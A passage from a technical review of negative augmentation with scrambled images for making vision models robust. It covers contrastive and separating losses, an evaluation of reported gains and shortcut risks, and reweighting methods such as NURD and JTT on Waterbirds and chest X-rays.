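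Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, object that pushing outputs apart also reinforces answers that were already wrong, as with the 0.20 above. They apply their own loss only to answers that score better than the average of several attempts. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026), which works with videos, blocks the gradient through the output for the altered video, so training changes only the output for the original. The uniform loss instead acts only on the output for the scrambled copy.

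### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss works on the vector $g(x)$ that the network computes just before its last linear step. It measures how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each image $i$ in the batch, called the anchor, the other images of the same class form the positive set $\mathbb{P}_i$. The negatives are the images of other classes and all the scrambled copies, including the anchor's own. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, the loss for one anchor is

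$$-\frac{1}{|\mathbb{P}_i|}\sum_{j \in \mathbb{P}_i} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in \mathbb{Q}_i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $\mathbb{Q}_i$ contains every positive and negative. The loss falls when the anchor moves towards intact images of its class and away from everything else.

Two images of intact keeshonds share a coat pattern and a body shape, while an intact keeshond and a scrambled one share only the coat pattern. Using the coat pattern lowers the loss by making the positives more alike, but also raises it by making the scrambled negatives more like the intact images. Training favours body shape because it brings the positives together without doing the same for the negatives. A local cue can still survive if it helps enough with the positives, so this loss suppresses local cues less strictly than the uniform loss does.

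The temperature $\tau$ determines how much a scrambled copy counts relative to an ordinary negative. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to its own scrambled copy and 0.1 to an ordinary negative. The scrambled copy's term in the denominator is then $\exp(0.5/\tau)$ times as large as the ordinary negative's. At $\tau = 0.1$ this factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, so one scrambled copy counts as much as 148 ordinary negatives. At $\tau = 0.5$ the factor is $e \approx 2.7$.

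With one positive at a similarity of 0.8 and a hundred ordinary negatives at 0.1, including the scrambled copy raises the loss from 0.087 to 0.204 at $\tau = 0.1$, but only from 3.24 to 3.27 at $\tau = 0.5$. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and scrambled copies tend to be among them.

Qin and colleagues recommend this loss over the other two because it performed best in their experiments and also draws images of the same class together. Part of its advantage comes from that second effect, which is unrelated to scrambling. The loss can be low whatever class the last linear layer assigns to the scrambled copy, as long as the copy's vector points in a different direction, so it doesn't train the model to be uncertain about scrambled images.

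The loss needs positives for each anchor, and small batches often lack them. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has a 60% chance of being the only one of its class, compared with under 2% in a batch of 4,096. When an anchor has no positives, the formula divides by zero, so an implementation has to skip that anchor.

The same loss is easier to justify for language. NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP, adds altered captions as negatives. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes how it swaps content words, so that "a black dog beside a white car" might become "a white dog beside a black car". The model is trained to match each image to its own caption more closely than to any other caption in the batch, altered or not. The altered caption makes a suitable negative because it uses the same words but describes the picture falsely. It is less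 clear that a shuffled photograph of a dog should be a negative, because its tiles still show parts of a dog.

### Contrastive learning without labels

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, applied the idea to convolutional networks that learn without labels. In this kind of training, the positive is another view of the same image, for example with a different crop and different colours. In the method called MoCo, the ordinary negatives are other images, whose vectors the system keeps in a memory bank. Ge and colleagues added one scrambled negative per image. With $z_i$ for the anchor's vector, $z_p$ for the positive, $z_n$ for the ordinary negatives and $z_{ns}$ for the scrambled one, the loss is

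$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau) + \exp(\alpha\, z_i^\top z_{ns}/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(z_i^\top z_n/\tau)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for similarity to the scrambled image, and placing it inside the exponential makes a large difference. With a similarity of 0.3, $\tau = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 2$, multiplying the whole term by $\alpha$ from outside would double the scrambled image's contribution to the numerator of the gradient, the same as using two scrambled copies. Placing $\alpha$ inside multiplies that contribution by $2e^{1.5} \approx 9$. This factor grows as the scrambled image becomes more similar to the anchor. A smaller memory bank also increases the influence of the scrambled negative, because there are then fewer ordinary negatives.

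Another method, BYOL, has no negatives at all and only draws two views of an image together. For vectors of length one, Ge and colleagues changed its loss to

$$2 - 2\alpha - 2z_i^\top z_p + 2\alpha\, z_i^\top z_{ns},$$

with a small $\alpha$ of 0.05. Adding a random other image as a negative instead cut accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 78.8% to 57.2%, while the scrambled negative left it unchanged. So BYOL doesn't tolerate just any negative.

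To make a scrambled image, Ge and colleagues choose a random tile size between 16 and 72 pixels, cut tiles of that size from random places in the photograph, lay them out in a grid and crop the result to 224 × 224. This takes 196 of the smallest tiles or 16 of the largest. Unlike shuffling, it can leave out parts of the photograph. Varying the tile size exposes the network to texture at several scales and makes it harder to identify scrambled images by their seams. Rotating and flipping the tiles as well lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.4%. Ge and colleagues suggest leaving large tiles unaltered so that the scrambled image keeps as many of the original's local features as possible.

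Scrambled images are hard negatives, meaning that an ordinary network gives them representations similar to the anchor's. In a standard MoCo network, the average similarity to the anchor was 0.94 for positives, 0.30 for scrambled copies and 0.0002 for random other images. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2025) generate artificial hard negatives for vision transformers in *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives*, but these don't target local cues.

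On the 100-class subset, the average similarity between an image and its scrambled copy fell from 0.40 without the new term to 0.33 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.16 at $\alpha = 3$. But a large $\alpha$ also made the original task harder. As $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 5, the similarity of positives (two views of the same image) fell from 0.93 to 0.75, so the network was losing features that the two views share.

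Accuracy fell most where local detail matters most. At $\alpha = 3$, accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising it as a dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. This would be expected if the penalty removes useful evidence along with nuisances, since a dog's outline identifies it as a dog but often doesn't identify its breed.

### A training recipe

Qin and colleagues train in two stages, first on 224-pixel images and then, in fine-tuning, on 384-pixel ones. They use scrambled copies in both, which worked better overall than using them in either stage alone. Each training step goes as follows:

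1. Apply positive augmentation to the batch, if any. Qin and colleagues use it only in pre-training.
2. Copy every augmented image and scramble the copy.
3. Run the network on both sets of images.
4. Compute cross-entropy on the unscrambled images and the chosen negative loss on the scrambled copies or the pairs.
5. Multiply the negative loss by $\lambda$, add it to cross-entropy and update the network.

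Scrambling comes after positive augmentation so that each scrambled copy has the same colours and distortions as the unscrambled image. If their colours differed, training could reduce the L2 and contrastive losses by making the model sensitive to colour, which positive augmentation is meant to prevent.

These are the settings for ViT-B/16:

| Scramble | Pre-training, 224 pixels | Fine-tuning, 384 pixels |
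|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 32-pixel tiles, 7 × 7 grid | 64-pixel tiles, 6 × 6 grid |
| Rotate | 16-pixel tiles, 14 × 14 grid | 32-pixel tiles, 12 × 12 grid |
| Infill | replaces 60 of 196 patches | replaces 216 of 576 patches |

Fine-tuning shuffles images on a 6 × 6 grid. When people sorted images shuffled on the same grid into 16 broad categories, they kept about three quarters of their accuracy, so a label meaning "no idea" is hard to justify for the shuffled images.

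Qin and colleagues report that varying the tile size from 16 to 96 pixels changed accuracy by less than half a point. This makes the method easy to use, but it is a little surprising, because a 96-pixel tile holds 36 times as much of the image as a 16-pixel tile, so the two sizes should preserve very different cues for the loss to penalize. Half a point is also as large as some of the gains they report, so tile size could still have a real effect within that range.

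They tried $\lambda$ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and chose by accuracy on held-out images. The best value was usually 1.5, which they suggest as the default. Some models that used shuffling and pre-training on ImageNet-21k did better with 0.5. For the contrastive loss, a temperature of 0.5 worked better in pre-training and 0.1 in fine-tuning. With the similarities assumed earlier, a scrambled copy therefore affects the loss far more in fine-tuning, where batches are also smaller (512 images instead of 4,096).

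The scrambled copies double the number of images in each training step, which roughly doubles the computation. To check whether this alone could explain their results, Qin and colleagues trained an ordinary ViT-B/16 with batches of 8,192 instead of 4,096. Its accuracy on ImageNet-1k fell from 77.6% to 76.0%. But the number of passes through the data stayed the same, so the model made only half as many updates with the larger batches. Training the ordinary model for longer would be a fairer control. Rezaei and colleagues did this for their vision-language method, which added 39% to the training time. The ordinary model still performed worse when they doubled its training time.

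### Pulling altered images closer

Guo, Stutz and Schiele take the opposite approach in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023), treating sensitivity to damaged patches as a weakness to fix. They replace 10% of an image's patches with random noise and train the network to compute nearly the same features as it does for the original image. In one of their examples, the noise cut a model's confidence in the right class from 63.8% to 17.3%.

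A small second network $C$ chooses which patches to cover. It learns to pick the ones that change the features of the classifier $F$ the most, while $F$ learns to change as little as possible:

$$\min_F \max_C\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{align}(x, \hat x)\right].$$

Here $\hat x$ is the damaged image, and $\mathcal{L}_{align}$ is the distance between the features of $x$ and $\hat x$, averaged over all the attention layers. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.005. This distance is added to the loss, so training reduces it, whereas the L2 loss of Qin and colleagues increases the distance between outputs. Choosing the patches deliberately helped more than choosing them at random.

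The two methods are compatible, since a model can keep its answer when a few patches are missing and still become uncertain when the whole image is scrambled. A dog with a tenth of its patches missing is still visibly a dog, so the model should give the same answer as for the intact image. Pushing outputs apart makes sense when the alteration removes the features that identify the class and leaves mainly nuisance features.

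It is sometimes unclear whether a damaged image still supports the original answer. Guo and colleagues found that their second network often covers key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes. If two classes differ only in the covered part, the image no longer supports that answer, and pulling its features back toward the original's teaches the model to guess from what remains. Infill, which replaces about a third of the patches, may or may not preserve the answer, depending on how much of the animal extends beyond the covered block.

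Rezaei and colleagues combine both directions in one loss. For each image they make a copy that keeps the relevant information, for example by changing the colours slightly, and a copy that removes it, by masking 80% of the patches or cropping to 30% of the image. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the similarity of the model's outputs on these copies to its output on the original, measured by minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss is

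$$-\log\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\exp(s^-/\tau)}.$$

Once $s^-$ is far below $s^+$, the loss is almost zero, so pushing the outputs further apart barely reduces it.

Before training, they also tested their alterations on an existing model. Those meant to keep information lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and those meant to remove information lowered it by more than 14. This check is sensible, but it can't show what kind of information an alteration removes. Shuffling would also count as removing information, even though beaks and grass can both remain in the shuffled image.

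Whether shuffling should be a positive or negative augmentation also depends on the task. The traces that identify a computer-generated picture survive shuffling, so *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) uses it as a positive augmentation and trains the detector to label shuffled fakes as fake. This improved detectors built on CLIP, which already represents image content well. Several other convolutional networks and transformers got worse or failed to learn, apparently because they needed the layout to learn the task.

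## Judging whether the objectives worked

Qin and colleagues report that negative augmentation makes vision transformers more robust in more than twenty settings. The gains are mostly real but small, usually around one percentage point. It is harder to show that they come about because the model relies less on the local cues that survive scrambling.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding scrambled copies to the training of a ViT-B/16. AugMix, like Rand-Augment, is a positive augmentation method, but its designers aimed it specifically at robustness. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and its corrupted version has the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C.

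| Baseline | Scramble and loss | Ordinary images | ImageNet-A | Corrupted images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-B/16 | rotate, uniform | 77.6 → 78.2 (+0.6) | 6.7 → 7.0 (+0.3) | 50.8 → 52.4 (+1.6) | 20.3 → 21.4 (+1.1) |
| With Rand-Augment | rotate, uniform | 79.1 → 79.3 (+0.2) | 7.2 → 8.1 (+0.9) | 55.2 → 56.4 (+1.2) | 23.0 → 23.8 (+0.8) |
| With AugMix | rotate, uniform | 78.8 → 79.1 (+0.3) | 7.7 → 8.2 (+0.5) | 57.8 → 58.5 (+0.7) | 24.9 → 25.7 (+0.8) |
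| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k pre-training | shuffle, L2 | 84.4 → 84.5 (+0.1) | 28.7 → 29.7 (+1.0) | 67.2 → 68.0 (+0.8) | 38.7 → 39.6 (+0.9) |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-21k pre-training | shuffle, uniform | 91.8 → 92.6 (+0.8) | – | 74.6 → 77.0 (+2.4) | – |

(Qin and colleagues print the Rand-Augment gain on corrupted images as 0.8, but their accuracies differ by 1.2.)

They report repeated runs only for the fourth row, with four each for the baseline and the L2 model. On ImageNet-R, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for the baseline and 0.2 for the L2 model. The gap of 0.9 points is roughly eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the other models vary about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on ImageNet-A. In that case, the other gains on ImageNet-R are probably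 real too, but the plain model's 0.3-point gain on ImageNet-A could easily be due to chance.

Positive augmentation helps much more than negative augmentation. Rand-Augment alone raises the plain model's accuracy by 4.4 points on ImageNet-C and 2.7 on ImageNet-R, and AugMix raises it by 7.0 and 4.6. Adding rotated copies improves ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.6 points for the plain model, 1.2 with Rand-Augment and 0.7 with AugMix. The shrinking gain suggests that the two methods probably overlap somewhat, but the remaining gain supports Qin and colleagues' view that negative augmentation complements positive augmentation.

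Better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain all of the gains on harder images. It might explain the plain model's gains, because a model that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on harder images as well. But in the model trained with Rand-Augment, adding rotated copies and the L2 loss left ordinary accuracy at 79.1% while raising the results on ImageNet-C by 1.5 points and on ImageNet-R by 0.8. The model pretrained on ImageNet-21k also gained far more on the shifted test sets than on ordinary images.

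The improvement is slightly less consistent than Qin and colleagues suggest. Training with shuffled copies and the L2 loss lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.0% to 22.6% with Rand-Augment, but raised it by 0.8 points with AugMix. With the L2 loss, rotation did better than shuffling under both augmentations, even though rotated images keep more of their shape. This counts slightly against the theory that the method works by penalising everything except shape. But the rotated tiles were half as wide as the shuffled ones, which may have affected the result.

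### Batch size, training stage and severity

When Qin and colleagues doubled the plain model's batch size as a control, its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 20.3% to 19.3%. But the control used only half as many updates, so longer ordinary training might still help as much as scrambled copies do.

They also tested whether the copies matter more in pre-training or in fine-tuning. All the models below used Rand-Augment and shuffled copies.

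| Stages with scrambled copies | ImageNet-1k, uniform loss: ImageNet-C | ImageNet-1k, uniform loss: ImageNet-R | ImageNet-21k, L2 loss: ImageNet-C | ImageNet-21k, L2 loss: ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55.2 | 23.0 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.3 | 23.0 | 67.9 | 39.0 |
| Pre-training only | 56.2 | 23.5 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Both | 56.2 | 23.4 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

Anyone who downloads a pretrained model and can only fine-tune it needs to know whether adding scrambled copies at that stage helps. For the model pretrained on ImageNet-1k, it had almost no benefit. For the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it produced most of the gain on ImageNet-C and a third of the gain on ImageNet-R. The CIFAR-100 result, the largest in the first table, also came from fine-tuning alone. The two halves of the table differ in both the loss and the pretraining data, so it isn't clear which difference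 made fine-tuning useful.

The benefit is larger on more heavily damaged images. With Rand-Augment, rotated copies and the uniform loss added 0.7 points at the mildest of ImageNet-C's five levels, 1.8 at the fourth and 1.5 at the worst. Part of that increase could come from having more errors to correct, but the odds of a correct answer also rose more, by 3% at the mildest level and 7% at the worst. You'd expect this if the model had come to depend less on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy first. But you'd expect the same pattern even if that detail were a good cue on clean photographs, so it doesn't show that the model had been using nuisances.

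### What scrambling adds to the contrastive loss

Qin and colleagues recommend the contrastive loss, but most of its benefit comes from drawing images of the same class together, not from scrambling. The right test of scrambling is therefore to compare this loss with and without scrambled copies.

| Baseline | Scrambled copies | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
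| Plain ViT-B/16 | none | 78.7 | 8.1 | 53.5 | 22.8 |
| | shuffled | 78.9 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 23.2 |
| | rotated | 78.9 | 8.6 | 54.1 | 23.6 |
| With Rand-Augment | none | 79.7 | 8.9 | 57.6 | 24.7 |
| | shuffled | 79.7 | 8.9 | 57.8 | 24.7 |
| | rotated | 79.9 | 9.4 | 58.4 | 25.4 |
| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k pre-training | none | 84.1 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 39.2 |
| | shuffled | 84.3 | 30.8 | 68.1 | 38.6 |

For models trained with Rand-Augment on ImageNet-1k, adding the contrastive loss raised the ImageNet-R score from 23.0% to 24.7%, with or without shuffled copies. The 1.7-point gain therefore can't be attributed to negative augmentation. Shuffling added 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the other three test sets.

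Rotated copies added between 0.5 and 0.8 points on the three shifted sets, about a quarter of the total improvement over the model with no contrastive loss. With AugMix, they added 0.8 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.2 on ImageNet-C and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, shuffled copies raised accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-C, but lowered it by 0.6 on ImageNet-R, to 38.6%. On ImageNet-R, the model with no extra loss scored 38.7% and the one with the L2 loss scored 39.6%. So with a large pre-training set, the contrastive loss isn't clearly the best choice, at least for cartoons and other artistic renditions.

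### Dropped cues or detected seams

A model can satisfy any of the three losses by recognising scrambled images from the seams between tiles, without changing how it classifies intact ones.

In the earlier two-class example, shape contributes 4 points of evidence and local detail contributes 3. One model lowers the uniform loss by ignoring local detail. Another gives each class 50% when it detects seams and otherwise adds up all the evidence. Both get the best possible score on scrambled images. But when a cartoon's misleading local detail contributes −2 points, the model that ignores local detail still gives the right class a probability of 98%, while the seam detector gives it 88%, the same as an untreated model.

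Ge and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could detect such seams with a single layer. Detecting them would be slightly harder for a vision transformer when tile edges fall on patch edges, because then no patch contains a seam. The transformer could still detect the shuffling by comparing the borders of neighbouring patches through attention, or from misplaced content such as sky at the bottom of the picture.

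#### Accuracy on scrambled images

Qin and colleagues' retrained models score near chance on scrambled images, but this shows only that the training did what the losses reward. Both models in the example would pass the same test. A near-chance score is also not clearly human-like, since Burgert and colleagues' participants could still sort most 6 × 6 shuffled images into broad categories.

The gains on ImageNet-R are better evidence, because its cartoons have no tile seams. A model that had learned only to detect seams would do no better on them than before, so the training must have changed how the model handles unscrambled images too. But an extra loss can help in ways unrelated to local cues, such as by making the model less overconfident or slowing overfitting. Qin and colleagues' attention maps don't rule this out, because they show only a few images that the original model got wrong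 and the retrained one got right.

#### Texture bias

Negative augmentation also lowered the plain model's texture bias, from 71.7% to 66.5% with rotated copies and the uniform loss, and to 67.2% with the L2 loss. Cue-conflict images have no tile seams either, so learning to detect seams wouldn't by itself lower the bias.

The change is still modest. The retrained model chose texture about twice as often as shape, compared with 2.5 times as often before. The baseline with Rand-Augment and ImageNet-21k pre-training scored 57.5% without shuffled images, so those ordinary improvements are associated with a drop nearly three times as large. Adding shuffled copies to that baseline lowered the score only to 56.4% with the uniform loss and 54.7% with the L2 loss.

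A drop of 1.1 points could be chance. Kim and colleagues note that the images in the cue-conflict test come from just 160 pictures of shapes and 48 of textures, so they are far from independent. Many of the images are also hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

Because the score is a ratio, a fall from 71.7% to 66.5% could mean 22% fewer texture answers, 28% more shape answers or some mixture. If only the shape answers increased, the model would be using local texture as much as before. Ge and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting both counts. As they increased the penalty for similarity to scrambled images (α), accuracy fell steadily on texture labels and rose steadily on shape labels.

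A model that becomes less biased towards texture doesn't necessarily use global shape better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* compares models trained with stylized images, with adversarial examples or with only the most active units in each layer. All three methods raised the usual shape-bias score substantially but barely helped models recognise objects from the arrangement of identical pieces. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) warns against attributing gains in robustness to a shift towards shape, because an augmentation can increase shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

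#### Texture images without seams

The best evidence against seam detection comes from Ge and colleagues' work with convolutional networks. They made a second kind of negative by taking two square pieces of a photograph, one from the centre and one from a random place, and using a texture-synthesis algorithm to generate a new image from them pixel by pixel. If the photograph shows a dog, the new image has the dog's fur and colours but no dog and no tile edges.

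They then trained networks with only the tiled negatives and measured the similarity between photographs and both kinds of altered image:

| Penalty α | Similarity to tiled images | Similarity to seamless texture images |
|---|---|---|
| No scrambled negatives | 0.404 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.190 |

At α = 3, similarity to the tiled images fell by 61%, and similarity to the seamless ones fell by 54% even though the loss never penalised it. If the network had mainly learned to detect seams, similarity to the seamless images would have stayed near 0.41. A general loss of similarity can't explain the fall either, because the similarity between two views of the same photograph dropped by only 0.07. Training with only the texture images as negatives, which have no seams, also reduced similarity to the tiled images, from 0.404 to 0.368.

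Ge and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known shortcut. A network that learns by matching two crops of one photograph can match them by colour and learn little about objects. Random colour changes normally prevent this. Without them, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 70.4%, compared with 77.9% for the standard method. Adding tiled negatives raised it to 76.4%.

A tiled image has nearly the same colours as the original, so matching by colour was now penalised. A network that recognised the negatives by their seams could have kept matching by colour, and its accuracy would have stayed near 70%. The negatives recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, so they can suppress a specific cue. But this test used convolutional networks and tiles of varying size, whereas Qin and colleagues trained transformers on only one tile size in each stage, which makes seams easier to learn.

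These results also don't exclude a subtler shortcut. A network might learn to detect disorder in general, such as the absence of any coherent object, and discount local cues only in disordered images. Seamless texture images are disordered too, so their similarity would fall, but the network might rely on the grass in an intact photograph of a cow as much as before.

### When suppressing local cues hurts

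The penalty can improve accuracy on sketches while reducing it on photographs. Ge and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder without labels on the 100-class subset, three times for each setting, and obtained these average accuracies:

| Penalty α | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scrambled negatives | 77.88 | 43.08 | 28.24 | 32.92 |
| 2 | 79.35 | 45.13 | 31.76 | 34.78 |
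| 3 | 75.58 | 44.45 | 34.03 | 36.89 |

A moderate penalty improved every score. Raising α from 2 to 3 added another 2.3 points on sketches and 2.1 on ImageNet-R but lowered the score on ordinary images by 3.8. The standard deviations between runs were all below 0.9 points, so the trade-off is real. It makes sense because a sketch has an outline but little natural texture, whereas texture often helps in a photograph.

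The loss of ordinary accuracy was larger on the full ImageNet-1k, where Ge and colleagues trained each network once. Setting α to 3 cut ordinary accuracy from 67.6% to 60.8% and raised accuracy on sketches by only 1.3 points, from 17.5% to 18.8%. Keeping α at 2 and using fewer ordinary negatives, which also increases the influence of the scrambled one, gave 67.3% on ordinary images and 19.5% on sketches. An α of 3 was therefore too strong, and most of the loss was avoidable. A plausible reason for the larger loss is that a thousand classes include many more that differ only in detail, like the dog breeds on which their networks lost accuracy.

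For some classes, most of the evidence is texture. Ge and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the seamless texture version of every ImageNet class. It got only 9.3% right overall and less than 2.5% in 343 of the 1,000 classes, so texture alone is usually not enough. But it got more than half right in 15 classes, including window screens and fields of rapeseed, which have no well-defined shape.

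Puli and colleagues warn that their use of shuffling can lead a model to ignore local semantic features like these and lose accuracy. Qin and colleagues found that average accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell, but large losses in fifteen of a thousand classes can have little effect on the average.

### A checklist for a fair evaluation

Someone who wants to know whether negative augmentation has reduced reliance on nuisances should check the following:

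1. **Equal training.** Give the baseline the same number of updates and roughly the same computation. If the method uses a contrastive loss, the baseline should use that loss without scrambled copies.
2. **A different negative.** Replace the scrambled copies with images that contain none of the original's local cues, such as random noise, and keep the loss the same. If robustness improves just as much, the explanation in terms of local cues is probably wrong.
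3. **Repeated runs.** Train each model several times and report the spread. Many of the reported gains are below one point, and chance alone can produce some of them.
4. **An unseen scramble.** Train against shuffled images, then test on rotated tiles, other tile sizes and seamless textures. Report confidence as well as accuracy.
5. **Seams without scrambling.** Take an intact photograph and slightly change the brightness of alternate tiles, which creates visible edges but leaves the object in place. A retrained model that suddenly becomes unsure is probably detecting seams. The reverse test is to shuffle the tiles and blend their edges, although blending can leave artefacts of its own.
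6. **Shape and texture separately.** Use Kim and colleagues' alternative to the cue-conflict test, which ranks the right answer among all the classes the model knows. Visual anagrams would test whether the model uses the arrangement of parts any better.
7. **Accuracy by class.** Look separately at dog breeds and other fine distinctions, and at classes such as rapeseed that have little shape.
8. **A named nuisance.** Choose a specific nuisance, change its relation to the label between training and testing, and compare the drop in accuracy with and without negative augmentation. Puli and colleagues do this for their own methods with Waterbirds, where the nuisance is the background behind a bird, and with chest X-rays, where it is the hospital.

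Testing on a named nuisance matters most, because ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R don't isolate one. Newer stress tests come closer to isolating the background but don't fully do so. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds another object or changes an adjective or the setting, and an image generator draws the result. An object detector then checks that the dragonfly is still there, and the procedure keeps the image on which a ResNet-50 does worst.

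After three rounds of edits, the tested models averaged 22.6% on edited images from ImageNet-A's classes, below their 27.1% on ImageNet-A itself. Here, it would be better to use only the edits that change the setting and not select for hard images. Even then, the generator draws a new dragonfly each time, so a wrong answer might be due to the insect rather than the background. Pasting the same animal onto different backgrounds is cruder, but it leaves much less doubt about what changed the model's answer.

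## Using scrambled images to reweight data or correct features

Qin and colleagues train a model to respond differently to scrambled images, but researchers can also use these images to measure nuisance features. If shuffling a photograph destroys the bird but leaves the background water recognizable, anything a model can still predict from the shuffled photograph must come from the water. Researchers have used such predictions to rebalance training data, and similar measurements to correct trained models at test time.

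### Reweighting the training images

Puli and colleagues tested reweighting on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In one version, both kinds are equally common, and 90% of the birds in the training set are on the matching background, compared with 10% in the test set. A rule based only on the background is therefore 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

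If we know each background $z$, we can remove its link with the label $y$ by giving each image the weight $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$. A bird on the matching background gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a bird on the other background gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. For 1,000 training images, this gives:

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
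| Landbird on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

In the weighted data, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background is useless for predicting the label. The same thing happens in general, because

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}\; p(y, z, x) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x \mid y, z),$$

and $y$ and $z$ are independent on the right-hand side.

Usually nobody has labelled the backgrounds. Puli and colleagues therefore replace $z$ with the shuffled image:

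1. Train a model to predict the label from shuffled images. This is the biased model.
2. Run it on a shuffled copy of each training image and record the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Divide the overall frequency of that label by this probability to get the image's weight.
4. Train a second model on the intact images with these weights.

The second model never trains on shuffled images, so it can't lower its loss by detecting seams between tiles. The possibility that a model could do this was a serious reason to doubt the separating losses.

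The biased model has to give accurate probabilities, however. Suppose it gives 0.85 and 0.15 where the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights become 0.59 and 3.33, and birds on matching backgrounds keep 61% of the total weight instead of 50%. Puli and colleagues prove a general bound on this kind of error. If $p_\perp$ is the ideal reweighted distribution and $p_T$ the one obtained from shuffled images, then

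$$\lVert p_\perp - p_T \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities from the shuffled image and those from the true nuisance, and $m$ is a bound on the root-mean-square of $1/p(y \mid T)$, which is large when some weights are large. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $m$ is about 4.8, so the bound on the distance is 0.24, and the actual distance is about 0.20.

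$\epsilon$ is zero if shuffling is a semantic corruption, as defined earlier, and the shuffled image preserves all the information the nuisance carries about the label. If shuffling destroyed all the information in the image, the biased model would give every bird a probability of 0.5. All the weights would then be 1, and the second model would be ordinary.

### NURD and Just Train Twice

Puli and colleagues used shuffled images in two existing methods for image classification. One, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NURD), uses the weights described above. The original method also has a second step, which looks for a representation of the image that leaves no remaining link between the nuisance and the label. When the shuffled image stands in for the nuisance, the intact image already meets this condition because its shuffled copy contains no further information about the label, so NURD reduces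 to weighted training.

Just Train Twice (JTT) is a cruder method that trains an ordinary model, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those images counted many times over. It assumes that the first model's mistakes come from relying on a nuisance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that signals such as errors can also reflect wrong labels or difficult images. Puli and colleagues instead train the first model on shuffled images, so that the images it gets wrong are more likely to show birds on the wrong background.

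JTT doesn't aim for exact independence. In the standard version of Waterbirds, which Puli and colleagues used for JTT, only 240 of the 4,795 training birds are on the wrong background (Ghosal and Li, 2023, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*). Each of the first model's mistakes counts 100 times, so if it got exactly those 240 wrong, they would carry 84% of the total weight, and the background would point to the wrong label most of the time. JTT relies on validation images with labelled backgrounds to choose settings that work in practice.

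The table shows the main results in percent. For JTT, the measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method and task | Ordinary training | With shuffled images | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NURD, Waterbirds | 68.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 with known backgrounds |
| NURD, chest X-rays | 65.3 | 77.0 | 81.7 with known hospitals |
| JTT, Waterbirds (worst group) | 72.0 | 89.0 | 86.5 with ordinary JTT |

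On Waterbirds, shuffled images worked almost as well as labelled backgrounds. The NURD figures are averages over ten runs with standard errors of one or two points, so the remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from noise.

In the X-ray task, 90% of the training images with enlarged hearts came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test set reversed this. Shuffling recovered about 70% of the gap between ordinary training and training with known hospitals. Masking the centre of the X-ray, where the heart is, worked slightly better, at 78.7%. Some differences between hospitals may extend over many tiles, in which case shuffling would destroy them.

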